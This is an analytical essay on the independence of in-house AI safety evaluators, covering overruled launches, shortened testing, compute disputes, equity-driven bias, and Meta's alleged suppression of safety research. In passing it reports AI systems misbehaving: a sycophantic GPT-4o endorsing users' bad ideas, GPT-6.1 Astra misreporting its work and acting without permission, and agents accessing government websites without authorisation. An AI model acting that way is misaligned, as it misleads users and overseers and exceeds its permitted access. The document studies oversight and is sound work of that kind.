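| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Safety and Security Committee; board | Chief executive appoints the group; the Foundation appoints the company's directors, who choose the chief executive |
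| Anthropic | Evaluators, through written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; also the Trust, for marginal risk arguments | Trust elects most directors, who choose the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | Safety teams, through a safety case | Internal governance body | Google's management | Google's management |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | Senior leaders | Chief executive | Chief executive, through his shareholder votes |
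| xAI | Risk owners | Management | Management | SpaceX, its parent company since February 2026 |

### Launches that went ahead anyway

OpenAI has admitted that it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, despite doubts among its own testers. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the update. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model had become so eager to please that it endorsed users' bad ideas and fed their anger.

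In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that launching had been the wrong call and promised to let such concerns block future launches even when nobody could quantify them. Management heard the testers' view, which nobody seems to have suppressed, but gave more weight to evidence that customers were pleased. This was a product update rather than a test for catastrophic danger, but an evaluator with a strong suspicion and only 40 volunteers is in a similar position to those testers.

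A company can also fail to ask for approval. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such uses, but Microsoft started the test without its approval, so the board's power to refuse had no effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied his account and then confirmed it.

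### Less time to test

Evaluators have complained in public about deadlines more often than about being overruled. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to finish the main tests of GPT-4o in a week to meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process", one employee told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

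The Wall Street Journal later reported that the evaluators had worked 20-hour days, had no time to check their results, and had cleared GPT-4o on incomplete data. Further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded an internal standard for persuasiveness. OpenAI's August 2024 system card rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium", a level at which the company's rules still permitted release. OpenAI might have made the same decision with more time, but it decided before its evaluators had finished their analysis.

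The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers much less time with its models before release. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Two years later, staff and outside groups had only days to test the newest models, and some people had less than a week with o3. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

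That is a reasonable defence for automated tests, but not for uplift trials, which take as long as the volunteers need. Testers looking for problems nobody has thought of yet also need time. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

A rough calculation shows how much a deadline can matter for that kind of search. Suppose a dangerous behaviour turns up at random, on average once every 40 days of one tester's work. Five testers working a five-day week put in 25 tester-days, so their chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − e^(−25/40), or about 46%. Over four weeks, the chance rises to about 92%. With only one week, the evaluators would miss the behaviour more than half the time, and could then truthfully report that they found nothing.

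### Computing power and closed teams

Safety staff also compete with the rest of the company for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

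The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it applied to a fixed amount of computing power. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a team that kept 20% of the 2023 machines would have 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 1.25% after four. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that nobody had made clear how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. These people said the team never came close to receiving its share, however the 20% was calculated, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

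Leike resigned that month. He wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

Superalignment did long-term research and did not decide whether a particular model was safe to release, so its fate is better evidence about promises of resources than about companies hiding bad test results. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a specific amount of computing power, but the team still had to ask management for chips and could not make management provide them. An in-house evaluator who needs a helpful-only copy of a model and the computing power to run it depends on the same people, usually without a public promise to point to.

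OpenAI later closed other teams. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage left, it disbanded the group he led, which advised on whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the team's roughly seven members to other parts of the company. Neither team ran pre-launch tests.

A reported closure in July 2026 would matter more for evaluators, because it concerned OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The two accounts conflict, but a large reorganisation might look like a closure to the staff it moved, even if managers saw it as a change of structure.

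Spreading evaluators among other teams can help, because product engineers may pay more attention to someone who sits near them. But evaluators who move into a product team usually end up reporting to a manager with a product to launch, much as the risk officer of Wells Fargo's branch division reported to a boss with sales targets to meet.

### Releases and training that developers delayed

Developers do sometimes act on safety concerns against their own interests. The best example in which in-house evaluators clearly played a part is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at completing long tasks without help, but it was less honest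 about what it had and had not done. It was also more inclined to press on without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a statement to the press, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont describes a delay, while Zeff reports that OpenAI scrapped the release and turned to improving future models. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he designated, and Jain's statement doesn't show that she made it. OpenAI gave the evaluators' findings as its reason, which is good evidence that management listened to them but not evidence that the evaluators could have stopped the launch if management had disagreed.

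The timing also made it easier for OpenAI to listen to its researchers. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. If OpenAI had released a model that its own researchers had found deceptive and prone to overstepping, and the model had then caused another incident, the consequences for the company would have been severe. The same findings might have met more resistance in a less eventful month.

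OpenAI paused training after agents had misbehaved in the real world, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In-house staff may well have argued for a pause beforehand, but OpenAI publicly attributed it to the incidents.

Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident having prompted it. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed AI legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry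 where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused some model launches.

Amodei explained that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. He did not say who made the decision or whether an evaluator's finding prompted it. Evaluators may have influenced it, since somebody had to judge the existing standard too low, but what Anthropic has made public shows only that management chose to wait.

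Anthropic reassigned staff to safety work as well as delaying the release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that dozens of technical staff had already moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following from the teams that build the models. This is the opposite of what happened to Superalignment, and it probably does more for safety work than the six extra weeks. But it still depends on management, because executives can move these people back.

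The cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors did not punish the company, though one day's price is little evidence of why they bought. An earlier delay probably hurt its business more. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and took the lead in the consumer market. This account, too, comes from the chief executive, who described the choice as the company's own.

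Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a training delay changes. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time and chips for later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a blatant pretence. Anthropic's management will decide in January whether the company has made enough progress to start training or should extend the delay.

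## How pay, shares and careers affect judgement

AI developers pay much of their staff's wages in shares, so an evaluator whose finding delays a launch may lose money. She may also lose her job, and her next one may depend on people who wanted the model released.

These interests can change a finding through knowing softening or sincere bias. Take the evaluator who saw 11 of 20 volunteers succeed with the model's help and 6 of 20 without it. If she softens the finding knowingly, she may believe the model is dangerous but write that the trial found no significant uplift because she is afraid of dismissal. If she is sincerely biased, she may conclude that the numbers are probably noise, although she would have found them alarming in a rival's model.

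Professional ethics work better against deliberate softening of results than against unconscious bias. An evaluator who knows she is softening a result also knows she is breaking a rule, and may stop out of shame or fear of exposure, whereas one who is biased without realising it believes she is already following the rule. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process that produces such bias "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

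Disclosure has the same weakness. If a developer stated in a system card that its evaluators owned shares, readers would look harder at the results, which might deter someone from deliberately skewing them. But the statement would not change how a sincerely biased evaluator interprets 11 against 6. Readers would have to guess how much to allow for her bias, and if she is like the people in the experiments below, she could not tell them.

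### Valuing a company for one side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can drop a client's point of view when they have a reason to. In one experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a company, and the other two advised them. All four read the same documents. Each adviser gave the client a report, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters asked for an impartial figure and paid advisers an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million.

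The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The advisers knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. The advisers also judged their own accuracy poorly. When the experimenters let them bet on their valuations, those close to the professors' figure were no more likely to bet than the others.

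Moore and his co-authors also varied the pay. Some advisers received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive extra money from the client afterwards. The pay scheme did not significantly affect the private valuations. In a further experiment every adviser received the flat fee, and the gap remained, with valuations of $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

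Shares may still matter. The first of these experiments had only 56 advisers, spread over six combinations of side and pay scheme, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The sums were also only a few dollars, whereas an evaluator may own shares worth millions. But the flat fee clearly did not make people impartial, and a fixed salary without shares might not make an evaluator impartial either.

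Advisers who hoped for more business from the client were less likely to endorse its valuation as it stood (17% did, compared with about half of the other advisers), but two-thirds of the changes they suggested moved the valuation further in the client's favour. Likewise, a long list of comments from an evaluator on a product team's safety claims is weak evidence that she is challenging the team, because the comments may push the claims further in the team's favour.

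The same paper reports an experiment with 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm. They read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle and decided whether to accept the company's treatment of each. Auditors who imagined working for the company accepted 29% of the treatments, and those who imagined working for an outside investor accepted 21%, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The auditors had reason to watch for bias, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

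The auditors' task is closer to an evaluator's, because an evaluator also often has to decide whether to accept someone else's account of an unclear case. The gap may be larger among the advisers partly because they argued for a client before they judged. An evaluator does the same if she helps write the company's case that a model is safe, or defends its safety record in public, and then has to interpret a test of that model. A developer could give those jobs to different people.

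### Experts who thought they knew who had hired them

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, came closer to real working conditions by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts attended free training in two standard tools for assessing offenders, then returned three weeks later to score files, at $100 each, for what they believed was a large legal case. A lawyer briefed them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. All the experts scored the same three main files, and only four guessed that the case was invented.

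Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. On a psychopathy checklist, the average gap was about three points, whereas two experts who score the same person for research usually agree within two. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, which should happen in fewer than 3% of pairs by chance.

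The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert showed the bias. But when Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to it, they named experts unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

Of these experiments, this one is the most worrying for salaried evaluators. The experts were trained professionals who used established tools, and their fee did not depend on the scores they gave, just as an evaluator's salary does not depend on the result of any one test. The briefing lasted 15 minutes, whereas an evaluator may have spent years among people who think well of the company. But a court case has two declared sides, and the lawyer told the experts which one they were on, while an evaluator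 may feel that her side is the safety team or the public.

The bias was smaller on the other tool, Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement. Developers could likewise leave less to evaluators' judgement by setting scoring rules before a test begins. For example, "Did the volunteer complete the procedure?" requires less judgement than "Did the model help substantially?", though somebody still has to decide what the answers mean for the safety framework.

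Later research suggests the effect is real but inconsistent. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a witness's allegation was credible. Each participant had a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. Their final ratings did not differ significantly by who had hired them. But participants working for the defence picked out more evidence against the witness than those working for the alleged victim's lawyers, though the difference was modest and only just statistically significant. Earlier, one research team had produced a bias with such letters, and another had failed to do so with the same ones.

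If evaluators behave like these participants, hiring may affect what they emphasise more than what they conclude. That could matter just as much in a system card, since readers see the summary and not the appendix. Otzipka and Volbert also had half their participants use a structured method, scoring each piece of evidence against every competing explanation. The method made no significant difference to the ratings or the choice of evidence, so a developer should not expect a better template to fix the problem.

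### Auditors the factory could not choose

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more reason for optimism. Factories there that are likely to pollute heavily must hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Before the experiment, auditors often charged less than the measurements alone should have cost, so some were evidently not taking them.

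*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to put about half of 473 factories under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly twice what the other factories reported paying. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also paid auditors by how closely their readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

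Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Factories subject to them then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because an honest report could bring a penalty. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at factories that could not choose their auditor, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest firms.

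An auditor who reports a measurement he never took knows what he is doing, so the Gujarat result mainly concerns auditors who knowingly soften their findings. It shows that a dishonest system can change quickly when financial incentives change, but it offers little evidence about auditors who sincerely see what their client hopes to see. Duflo and colleagues also could not separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced them as a package. They think the changes depend on one another. For example, repeat measurements do little if a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor more work. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change helped by itself, but no control group tested it separately.

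A developer cannot apply all of these safeguards to its own employees. A salaried evaluator works for one developer, and she would no longer be in-house if a regulator assigned her to a different one each year. But somebody outside the product teams could set her pay, and an outside group could repeat a random fifth of her tests without warning. Repeating a test works best when there is a right answer to compare the results with. An outsider can rerun an automated test on the same model in a day, whereas a second uplift trial takes weeks and its results may differ from the first by chance. Repeating her tests also would not reveal trials she never ran because her manager thought them unnecessary.

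Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied a credit-rating agency in which two teams of employees assessed the same kind of complex debt. The internal surveillance team judged the debt more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so distance from customers may improve a checker's judgement even if she stays on the payroll, though the teams may also have differed in other ways.

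### What employees of AI developers own

The sums at AI developers are far larger than those in any of these experiments. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. According to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each. At least 400 early hires held $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Their holdings raise the average, so it is a poor guide to what an evaluator who joined last year holds.

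Even an evaluator who wants to end her conflict of interest by getting rid of her shares may be unable to do so. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic holds the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to a stricter standard than its employees. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". But the directors they elect rely on test results from employees, who generally own shares.

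Anthropic's seven co-founders have the largest personal stakes. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, each stake is worth nearly $20 billion. Two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, have shared the release decision. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion. These pledges are described in the filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and their timing, amounts and recipients are undecided, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026).

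A founder who keeps the pledge will have a smaller personal interest in the share price. A 2% fall now costs each founder about $400 million on paper, and would cost about $80 million on the fifth they plan to keep. But the causes they want to support would bear the rest of the loss, and the founders presumably care about those too.

An evaluator who plans to give her shares to charities that work on AI safety still has an interest in a high share price. Anthropic matches some of its employees' gifts of shares by up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), so a $1 fall in the value of a donated share can cost a charity up to $4. The evaluator may find this interest easier to excuse than a wish to get richer herself.

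Other developers also pay in shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That December, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Because Alphabet earns so much from search and advertising, a single model release should usually matter less to its share price.

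### The personal cost of an unwelcome finding

A rough calculation shows how shares and the fear of dismissal compare. Suppose the evaluator holds $2 million in shares. Of these, $1.5 million are unvested, which means that she loses them if she leaves too soon. She expects her finding to delay the launch and take 2% off the share price, and she sees a 10% chance that the company will dismiss her for it. (All these numbers are invented.) Then:

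expected personal cost = (fall in share value × all shares held) + (chance of dismissal × unvested shares)

The fall in the share price costs her 2% of $2 million, or $40,000. The expected cost of dismissal is 10% of $1.5 million, or $150,000. If the chance of dismissal is only 1%, its expected cost is $15,000, which is less than she loses from the fall in the share price. The two costs are equal when the chance is about 2.7%.

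The table shows the formula's results for some rules a developer might adopt, assuming that requiring the board's approval to dismiss an evaluator would cut the chance of dismissal from 10% to 1%.

| Rule | Cost from share price | Cost from dismissal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $40,000 | $150,000 | $190,000 |
| Deferred cash instead of shares | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Board must approve dismissal | $40,000 | $15,000 | $55,000 |
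| Unvested shares vest on dismissal | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Deferred cash, and board must approve dismissal | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

A ban on owning shares, the most obvious remedy for a conflict of interest, would by itself remove only about a fifth of the cost here, because the evaluator would still forfeit $1.5 million in deferred cash if the company dismissed her. Protecting her against dismissal would remove much more. Most of the remaining cost would then come from the share price, so a rule on shareholding would become worth having.

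Letting unvested shares vest on dismissal removes that cost even if managers go on dismissing people. But the company would want an exception for misconduct, and a manager who wanted to get rid of an evaluator could then accuse her of it. Vested shares can also be at risk. OpenAI once told departing staff they could lose theirs if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Under such a rule, the evaluator would have $2 million at risk on dismissal instead of $1.5 million.

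The formula leaves out her salary, the trouble of finding another job and her conscience. It also treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. If all her holdings were 20 times larger, closer to the average at Anthropic, both costs would rise 20-fold and dismissal would still cost her more. But an employee who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to lose the job, so great wealth may free some senior evaluators to speak up. The most exposed person is probably a recent hire whose wealth is nearly all in unvested equity.

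She would also find the 2% fall much harder to foresee than her manager's reaction. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026), and at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of nearly 10%, as Faisal reports. A week after that, the shares rose on the day of the training announcement, so a safety delay does not necessarily lower the price. But she would face her manager's displeasure the next morning. Moore and colleagues argue that immediate and clear incentives sway judgement more than distant and uncertain ones, which is another reason to deal with dismissal first.

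Owning shares gives an evaluator only a weak reason to prevent a disaster, unless she thinks one is fairly likely. Some people defend share pay because a disaster would hurt the share price. But suppose she owns $2 million in shares, and hiding her finding creates a 1% chance of an incident that halves the share price. Her expected loss from hiding it is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000, while her expected loss from the fall in the share price if she reports it is $40,000. Most of the harm from a disaster would also fall on people who own no shares in the company.

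These calculations describe an evaluator who knowingly softens a finding after weighing what she would lose by reporting it in full. But the advisers on a flat fee gave a biased valuation even though they had nothing to gain from it, so a developer that removed the pressures of pay and dismissal would still have to deal with loyalty.

### Where evaluators work next

Loyalty to colleagues and hopes for the next job are hard to separate. Safety staff move between teams and between companies. In 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to work on AI reasoning. Jan Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Miles Brundage left OpenAI and later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI developers. These people are prominent, so their moves do not show how often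 ordinary evaluators take each path.

An evaluator's career hopes affect her judgement differently depending on who she wants to hire her. If she wants to join the team whose model she is testing, she has a reason to be easy to work with. Barring evaluators from joining a team for a period after they test its model would weaken that reason. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for internal auditors. But if she hopes to lead safety testing at a rival, or to work for an outside evaluator, a record of finding real problems should help her. Having such options also makes it safer for her to refuse to soften a result, because she would lose less if she were dismissed.

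An evaluator who wants to leave an AI developer has few other places to work. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a reputation for being difficult could hurt her chances at all of them. Nonprofits such as METR have no shares to offer, so she would take a large pay cut if she joined one. The difference in pay also affects external evaluators. One who hopes that Anthropic will hire her next year has a financial reason to please the company before she owns any shares in it.

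### Evaluators who fear the technology

Many evaluators took the job because they fear the technology, and they might consider their shares irrelevant to their judgement. Someone who thinks a model could help to kill thousands of people is unlikely to hide the evidence to save $190,000. If developers mostly hire such people for safety work, the experiments on auditors and paid advisers may overstate how much financial interests bias evaluators.

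Pay, shares and career prospects do not always stop employees from challenging their employer. Leike gave up a senior post over OpenAI's priorities, and OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that led the company not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. But evaluators who stay silent do not make the news, so we cannot tell from these cases how often evaluators speak up.

People's convictions influence which work they accept. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would assess defendants who might face the death penalty. The 9% who would work for the defence but not the prosecution opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 68% who would work for any side. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Safety teams plausibly attract people who are worried about AI in a similar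 way.

In the same survey, another 20% of the psychologists refused such cases altogether, and they too opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. If AI is similar, some of the people who fear it most will refuse to work for any developer, and the evaluators inside a company will be people who worry about AI but think working there is a good response.

Believing that her employer is more careful than its rivals can bias an evaluator. It gives her a reason to want the company to stay ahead, and she may see a delayed launch as a gain for more reckless companies. She may also decide not to fight over a result this time, so that she keeps her influence for a more dangerous model. Both judgements could be correct, but they favour the launch. Because she sees them as safety reasons, neither a code of ethics nor a ban on shares would make her suspicious of them.

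Murrie and colleagues found little sign that experts' personal beliefs protect them from favouring the side that hires them. According to Pacific Standard, the gap between prosecution and defence experts depended only on which side they thought had hired them, not on their experience, specialty or attitude to sex offenders. An evaluator's fear of a catastrophe may be much stronger than an expert's feelings about offenders, but the result still counts against the assumption that people who care about the danger will see it equally clearly whoever employs them.

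A fairly cheap experiment could settle more of this question. Researchers could give evaluators at several developers the same trial results, 11 successes against 6, and tell half that the model was their employer's and half that it was a rival's. They would have to disguise the experiment's purpose, as Murrie and colleagues did. If fear of the technology keeps evaluators honest with themselves, both groups should rate the model equally dangerous.

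## Who controls what evaluators write and publish

An evaluator who interprets her results without bias still depends on other people to pass them on. In the invented trial, a product manager and a lawyer moved the near-doubling of the success rate to an appendix without changing any numbers. After a worrying result, a company can also decline to commission a follow-up study, have lawyers cut the draft, soften the wording, lead the summary with something more reassuring, hold the report until the product is on sale, or refuse to publish it at all.

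The cases below come from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Most concern research papers or studies of social media, not tests for catastrophic danger. Evaluators probably have less control over a system card than these researchers had over their work, since a paper carries its authors' names while a system card is the company's own document.

### Why a company might not want to know

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant internal documents. A study that found a harm can help prove that the company knew about it and carried on, while a company that never ran the study has no such document to hand over.

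Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its product does a certain harm, and a cheap study would settle the question. If the harm is real and nobody studies it, lawsuits will cost $200 million. If the company finds the harm and does nothing, jurors will see the study and the cost will be $1 billion. If it finds the harm and fixes the product, it will lose $500 million of business and pay $50 million for past harm. (These figures are invented.)

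Once the company knew of the harm, it would choose the fix, because $550 million is less than $1 billion. But before it knows, running the study has an expected cost of 30% of $550 million, or $165 million, while not running it has an expected cost of $60 million. The study lowers the company's expected cost only if the fix loses it less than $150 million in business, so the company has the least reason to look for the harms that are most expensive to fix. A law that requires the study removes this choice. A developer's promise in its safety framework to run the study has a weaker effect, because the developer can rewrite the framework.

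In AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), six researchers allege that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research after Congress scrutinised the company in 2021. Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025. According to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*, Savage said Meta had told her not to study the kinds of harm children experienced in virtual reality, and Sattizahn recalled an order to erase evidence about children in Germany.

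A week later, senators from both parties described more of the allegations in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2025). They described a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review for research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Researchers reportedly could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to mention dieting or body image. When legal staff refused a study, they reportedly gave reasons such as "regulatory concerns" and the wish to avoid "actual knowledge" that children were using the platform. Some duties under US children's privacy law begin only when a company actually knows that a user is under 13.

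The senators relied on statements and internal documents from whistleblowers. Meta replied that the examples were cherry-picked, according to techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*.

The evidence about an earlier study is firmer because Meta's own documents came out in a lawsuit by US school districts. In 2020, Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran Project Mercury to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta ended the project without publishing the result.

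Meta and the school districts agree that Meta stopped the study but disagree about why. The districts allege that Meta buried causal evidence of harm. Legal Reader reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study was a pilot meant to overcome "expectation effects" and that Meta dropped it because it failed to do so. In such effects, people who expect to feel better without Facebook may say that they do, regardless of its real effect on them.

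That is a sound objection to the method, though some of Meta's staff did not believe that press coverage had shaped the answers, according to Fast Company South Africa. It was also a reason to design a better study, or to publish the pilot and explain its weakness. An AI developer could drop an uplift trial in the same way. A trial with 40 volunteers has real flaws, and a manager can cite them when declining to fund a trial with 200.

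### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

Lawyers can affect research at any stage, and attorney-client privilege makes their influence hard to see. Privilege lets a client withhold confidential legal advice, and the request for it, from the other side in a lawsuit. The client loses this protection if they use the advice to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct.

On 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied that exception to Meta in her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The order concerned four documents dated between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In them, Meta researchers passed on what lawyers had told them. Two contained advice to remove parts of research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators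 could use them. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harms to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation on harmful content that researchers had planned to give Meta's executives, so legal advice could affect what management heard as well as what the public read.

Meta did not dispute that the messages were accurate, so they are good evidence that its lawyers gave such advice. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on that advice to obscure its liability. This was enough to remove the privilege, but she said explicitly that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so.

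Two courts in California considered the same documents in January 2026 and upheld Meta's privilege. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, gives the courts' reasons. The federal court had sworn statements from employees who denied destroying evidence, and it found that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to describe findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

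An appeals court in Washington let Williams's order stand in July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion. Its decision therefore does not settle which court was right.

A different federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, took a narrower view of privilege in August, during a trial of several states' claims against Meta. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are generally business advice, which privilege does not protect. She also said that even where privilege protects a lawyer's instruction to change a report, a witness may be able to describe the original version. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she also doubted whether Sattizahn's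 work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. The jury never had to decide what role the lawyers had played, because Meta settled with 29 states for $17.1 billion, and she approved the deal within days, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

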